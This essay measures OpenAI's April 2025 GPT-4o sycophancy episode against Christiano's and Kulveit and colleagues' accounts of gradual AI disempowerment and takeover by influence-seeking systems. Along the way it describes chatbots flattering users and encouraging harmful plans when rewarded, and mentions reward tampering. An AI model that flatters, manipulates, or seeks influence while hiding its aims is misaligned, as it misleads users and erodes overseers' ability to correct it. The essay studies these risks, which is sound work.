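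Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can. In Christiano's story, companies, police forces and governments use it to optimize proxies such as profit or the number of complaints. The proxies work at first, but eventually companies make their profits mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces suppress complaints. For a while, people can fix such problems by improving the proxies and adding restrictions. Later the world becomes too complex for them to work out the fixes, so they also hand that job to systems that learn by trial and error and pursue something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a while.

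The second half of the essay describes a faster ending. Training tries out a vast number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some might involve seeking influence, and an influence-seeking system would score well because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. It would stay useful and inoffensive until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. A war or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, after which people couldn't get rid of the systems. Christiano finds it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking by default, but says he doesn't know how often. He presents both halves as what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want.

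*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), written about three months before the April update, puts less weight on the goals of any one AI system. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Shoppers and voters also have some deliberate control, but the paper treats it as less important than this dependence. For example, a state has a reason to educate its workers if it depends on their taxes, but can ignore them if it lives on oil revenue.

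If AI does most of the work, that dependence fades. Companies and governments that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't. When people lose influence in one area, their influence in others becomes harder to protect, since companies can use their new wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this can happen even if every AI system does what its makers specified.

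Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of culture comes closest to describing ChatGPT. Few people can get limitless affection, patience and understanding from other people, but AI can supply them. Companies already use A/B tests and recommendation algorithms to make content more addictive, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to find people's psychological weaknesses more efficiently. They also note that society has slowly developed cultural "antibodies", or learned defences, against dangers such as mass spam and social media addiction. They fear that AI will change culture faster than people can develop new ones.

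### Comparing the predictions with April 2025

These accounts make six claims that one can check against the episode.

| Claim | What happened with GPT-4o | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy parts from the goal | Users preferred a version that broke OpenAI's rule against flattery | Good |
| The measurements look good while things get worse | The A/B test and offline evaluations mostly favoured the update | Good |
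| The fixes are new proxies | OpenAI promised new tests and a longer-term measure of satisfaction, but also more weight for human judgement | Partial |
| Competition restores the pressure | OpenAI soon set new growth targets, but GPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4o | Partial |
| People can no longer notice or correct the problem | Users complained within days and OpenAI withdrew the update | Poor |
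| People suddenly lose control (in some versions) | Nothing of the kind happened | None |

The evidence that user approval diverged from what OpenAI wanted doesn't depend on how much the thumbs signal contributed to training. Even if memory or fresher data had caused all the flattery, users' approval in the A/B test would still have misled OpenAI when it decided to release the model.

Users may have wanted the flattery they got. Just before OpenAI's first statement, Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that it was at least plausible that the average user loved the validation. The episode would still fit Christiano's claim in that case, because he contrasts what people report with what is good for them.

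The episode fits Christiano's account of machine learning less well. He worries about machines that search through enormous numbers of strategies, but flattery is an old way to please people and doesn't take much searching to find. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users came closer to what he fears, because they learned to encourage harmful plans only when the user was likely to reward it, but nobody has shown that the April update made GPT-4o do this.

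The claim about misleading measurements fits better. OpenAI concluded that its testers had been "picking up on a blind spot in our other evals and metrics", so in April 2025 the testers' impressions were still more reliable than the metrics. Lambert quotes a related remark by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because people have measured the wrong thing. This holds only while people's impressions are sound. In Christiano's later stages they aren't, and advisers manipulate investors who want to improve the world into believing that they have improved it.

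These two good matches are also the least distinctive, because organisations were misled by their own targets long before AI. Finding the same problem in a chatbot should therefore make the gradual stories only slightly more believable. To use invented numbers, suppose someone gives such a story a 20% chance, and thinks an episode like this was 90% likely if the story is true and 70% likely if it is false. Afterwards they should give the story a chance of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.56), or about 24%. Evidence that people were losing the ability to correct AI could change the estimate much more, because we wouldn't expect it from ordinary mistakes.

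### New proxies and competition

On 2 May, OpenAI committed to blocking launches "based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals". A sycophancy test is one such proxy, and so is long-term user satisfaction, which OpenAI had promised three days earlier to weight heavily. Goedecke describes a cycle that could make satisfaction a misleading measure. A chatbot convinces someone that they're a genius. They publish a blog post that people ignore, or leave a partner who doesn't understand them the way the chatbot does, and then go back to the chatbot for comfort. A company that tracked satisfaction over several months might record this person as a happy, loyal user.

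But OpenAI's other remedies, such as giving hands-on testers more influence, relied on human judgement. Christiano also expects fixes to work at first, so the success of a fix in 2025 is only weak evidence against him. More distinctively, he predicts that people will eventually be unable to work out the fixes. The only faint sign of this so far is that developers now use language models to grade other models for sycophancy, partly because nobody could read so many long conversations. Christiano expects that checks on advanced AI will have to be automated and will then be subject to the same pressures as the systems they check. In April, though, anyone who read the replies could see what was wrong.

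There is better evidence for competitive pressure. Georgetown Law says that OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 before publishing its safety report, and a day later removed "mass manipulation" from its pre-release risk framework. The dates alone can't show that competition caused either decision, and neither was about GPT-4o's flattery. Lambert lists Character.AI, CHAI and Meta AI as major competitors of ChatGPT, and says they compete for people's time much as YouTube and Netflix do. He notes that heavier use also raises OpenAI's costs, but thinks the company must protect its large user base, its biggest advantage. By December, Altman was again asking staff to make better use of user signals.

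Yet competition can also discourage flattery. OpenAI withdrew HH when the model became an embarrassment, and later lawsuits and subpoenas have made sycophancy riskier for the company. The strong form of the claim is that a company that won't flatter its customers will lose them to one that will. The closest evidence for this is OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers in August 2025, but it retired the model six months later.

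### Why people could still correct the model

Both stories depend on people losing the ability to notice and correct problems, but in April 2025 people noticed the sycophancy and got it corrected. As Kulveit and colleagues' argument would suggest, this worked largely because OpenAI needs people to use ChatGPT and pay for it, so their ridicule mattered. If most of its customers had been other AI systems, a weekend of mocking screenshots might have had little effect.

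The model had also broken OpenAI's published rules, which gave users and staff a standard to judge it by. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about a different situation, in which each system follows its instructions and society drifts anyway. In this respect the episode is closer to Christiano's account.

Neither account says that people had already lost this ability by 2025, so the quick correction doesn't refute them. But it should count a little against them. A failure to correct the model would have been strong evidence for them, so anyone who thought such a failure likely should now be somewhat less worried.

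The correction is less reassuring because the people who complained were probably not the ones at greatest risk. Someone whose delusion ChatGPT has confirmed may be grateful. Goedecke also points out that developers on Twitter don't represent most of ChatGPT's users. The correction was also incomplete, because OpenAI went back to a version that people had already criticised. Two weeks later, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little evidence that the company had fixed anything.

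### A sudden jump after a slow rise

The flattery was easy to notice partly because OpenAI trained on users' ratings before release, so whatever the model had learned from them reached users in a single new version. Users could compare screenshots of similar behaviour and trace the change to that release, and OpenAI could restore an older version.

A social media feed can keep adjusting to each person as they use it. If ChatGPT learned from each user's ratings in that way, it might praise one person's poems and another's politics a little more each week. Nobody could trace the change to a release date, and users who compared their answers would find different faults. A rollback would also be harder, because OpenAI would have to undo a separate history for every user. ChatGPT's memory may already work a little like this. Lambert guesses that it might include recent thumbs ratings as well as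 stored facts, which would let ratings affect a user's answers without retraining.

The months before April give some idea of whether people notice slower changes, and complaints were common then. Goedecke wrote that people had been making fun of OpenAI's models for months, and he had already advised his readers to pretend that their work was someone else's when asking for an opinion on it. Before the April rollout, eWeek connected the problem to the update of 27 March and described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes, citing the technology site Ars Technica. Al-Sibai's *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT’s Personality Insufferable* also refers to weeks of complaints before the admission.

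Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* reproduces a post from 18 April, six days before HH's release, in which a user, Craig Weiss, called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". Weiss may have been reacting to the March version, or he may have been using HH as part of a test, since OpenAI hasn't said when it tested HH on users.

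Users noticed the slower rise, but OpenAI didn't reverse it. The company withdrew HH within days but left the March version in place for weeks and then restored it. Entrepreneur also reproduces a complaint from 27 April that GPT-4.1 was far too positive and that users had to "bully" it into criticism. OpenAI didn't withdraw that model either.

Speed may not explain the difference, because the April version was also more extreme. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, said he began receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories" of intelligence and consciousness as usual when the update came out, though he called this purely anecdotal. OpenAI may have acted because the flattery had become so bad and embarrassing, regardless of how quickly that happened.

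A simple model shows how speed could still matter. Suppose people complain loudly only when a chatbot is much more flattering than they're used to. Each update adds r points of flattery, and before the next one people get used to a fraction a of the difference. If g is the gap between the chatbot's behaviour and what they're used to, then

$$g_{\text{next}} = (1-a)\,g + r$$

and the gap settles at r/a. Say that people get used to half the difference each time and complain loudly when the gap exceeds 3 points. If every update adds 1 point, the gap never passes 2, so there is no outcry even after 20 updates have added 20 points. A single jump of 4 points causes an outcry at once. (These numbers are invented too.)

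Some people don't adjust in this way. New users haven't got used to an older version, and others compare ChatGPT with its rivals. OpenAI can also avoid the problem by giving every version the same test and setting a fixed limit on flattery.

If developers mostly correct sudden changes, the episodes that become famous will be the ones that were easiest to catch. The April 2025 episode would then make correcting AI systems look easier than it usually is. Goedecke has a similar worry. He thinks the backlash came because HH was bad at flattery and "coming on too strong", and that the incentives to build a more convincing flatterer will remain.

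### Was there any sign of influence-seeking?

Nothing in the episode supports the second half of Christiano's essay. OpenAI replaced the model when it chose to, and nothing published suggests that the model resisted or had a hidden aim.

Christiano fears influence-seeking systems, meaning systems that tend to gain power and numbers, because selection favours whatever survives and spreads. Social influence is only one way to do that. Flattery does influence people, so it is easy to confuse with influence-seeking in this sense. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out the same confusion in a Vox article about the essay.

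The flattery alone doesn't rule out influence-seeking. Christiano expects early influence-seekers to look innocuous, provide useful services and help people feel happy, and a flattering chatbot could fit that description. But training and selection on users' approval already explain GPT-4o's flattery without a hidden aim. The reward tampering that Denison and colleagues found in sycophantic models was very rare and needed specially designed training.

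Christiano's remarks on warning shots may be more relevant. He thinks people may not respond to the danger until they have had a clear warning, and that they may never see a medium-sized failure if they're good at stopping small ones. OpenAI was right to roll the update back quickly, but doing so may have made the episode seem less serious and made it easier for the company to keep using user approval in training.

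### Four ways to read the episode

Critics such as Emmett Shear see the update as an early instance of a failure that will get worse as models improve. Shear argues that slightly too much training on example answers makes a model somewhat ineffective, while slightly too much reinforcement learning makes it exploit whatever signal the developer used, including users' approval. GPT-4o's flattery was crude and easy to notice, but a more capable model could learn what works on each person and avoid looking like a flatterer.

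Small incidents can help us understand larger risks. Kulveit and colleagues discuss "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and researchers could easily bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues treat this as an early example of culture spreading because machines reproduce it easily, though they acknowledge that it has done little harm.

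A withdrawn chatbot update is still a very long way from humanity losing control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The April episode gives little support to that assumption, since OpenAI withdrew the update days after completing the rollout. A later model that scored well on sycophancy tests but misled people more effectively in ordinary conversations would be evidence for Shear's reading.

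Lambert and Willison treat the episode more like an ordinary engineering failure. Willison compares OpenAI's second statement to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. Complicated software often fails when engineers change several things at once, and they usually respond by finding the cause and adding a test. Lambert says the whole episode lasted about three and a half days. He mentions Anthropic's Claude 3.7 as another slightly strange release, which many programmers thought was worse than its predecessor. He also wonders whether HH was a better assistant for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

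This reading explains the release well, but it explains less well why OpenAI tolerated the March version, since the company already knew about that version's fault when it chose to restore it. Lambert doesn't think one more test will settle the matter. He expects training on checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, to reach its limits, but he thinks training on human preferences "will never fully be solved". The ordinary-error reading would be much stronger if OpenAI's records showed that the flattery came from an accidental interaction between otherwise harmless changes, and if later models stayed candid once the company tested for flattery.

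Goedecke sees sycophancy as a problem already familiar from social media. He calls it a "dark pattern", a design that tricks users into doing things they'd rather not do, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Constant praise can likewise keep people talking to a chatbot longer than they would choose to, much as someone might open a feed of short videos for a minute and close it an hour later. People can object to this without a theory of AI catastrophe. Some readers told Goedecke that sycophancy couldn't be a dark pattern if nobody intended it. He replied that a broken unsubscribe button harms the user whether or not the company broke it on purpose, and that he considers the sycophancy largely deliberate anyway.

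OpenAI's interest in the daily return rate supports this reading. Lambert's report counts against it, because he said the people who train models' behaviour weren't thinking about retention. Mikhail Parakhin's explanation suggests a different motive. He recalled users taking offence at phrases in their stored profiles such as "has narcissistic tendencies", and a company might flatter people to avoid upsetting them, without trying to keep them talking. It would help to know whether chatbots flatter people more when their makers earn money from time spent, as with advertising, than when businesses pay for the chatbot's work.

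Comparing the episode to social media is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' account, since they use addictive feeds as an example of what AI could make worse. But social media also gives some reason to doubt stories of gradual AI failure. Companies have optimised feeds for engagement for many years, and although this has done harm, people can still criticise, regulate and leave the platforms.

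John Pressman, who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's statement gave too little detail for the public to tell whether the company had been careless or had released HH despite taking every reasonable precaution. If it had been careless, it could do better by taking more care. The second explanation would be bad news, because it would mean that reasonable precautions were not enough. He considered the lack of detail a bigger problem than the flattery itself.

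Later reporting partly rebuts Pressman, because it shows considerable carelessness in the decision to release HH, but he is still right about the training. Results for the single-change versions would help decide between Shear's reading and Lambert's. If the thumbs signal alone had produced most of the flattery, the episode would be a clearer case of a proxy going wrong.

### What would tell these readings apart

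More than one of these readings can be correct. A company that wanted users to return could have made an ordinary mistake in weighting their approval, and the result would also be a small example of what Christiano describes. The readings differ more about what will happen as models improve.

If the problem was ordinary error, better tests should make chatbots more candid in real use as well as in tests. If it was an early instance of gradual failure, only the test scores should improve. A developer could check this by having independent reviewers read a sample of real conversations each year, with users' permission, and publishing their judgements beside its automated scores. Kulveit and colleagues want similar checks on a larger scale, with closer monitoring of deployed AI systems and their influence on users.

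Tracking how long corrections take would also help. OpenAI withdrew HH less than a week after releasing it. Users began complaining about the March version within weeks of its release, but it took more than four months for GPT-5 to replace GPT-4o as the default model. Christiano's story implies that such delays will grow as AI systems become harder to understand and more people depend on them. Two cases from one company are far too few to show whether that is happening.
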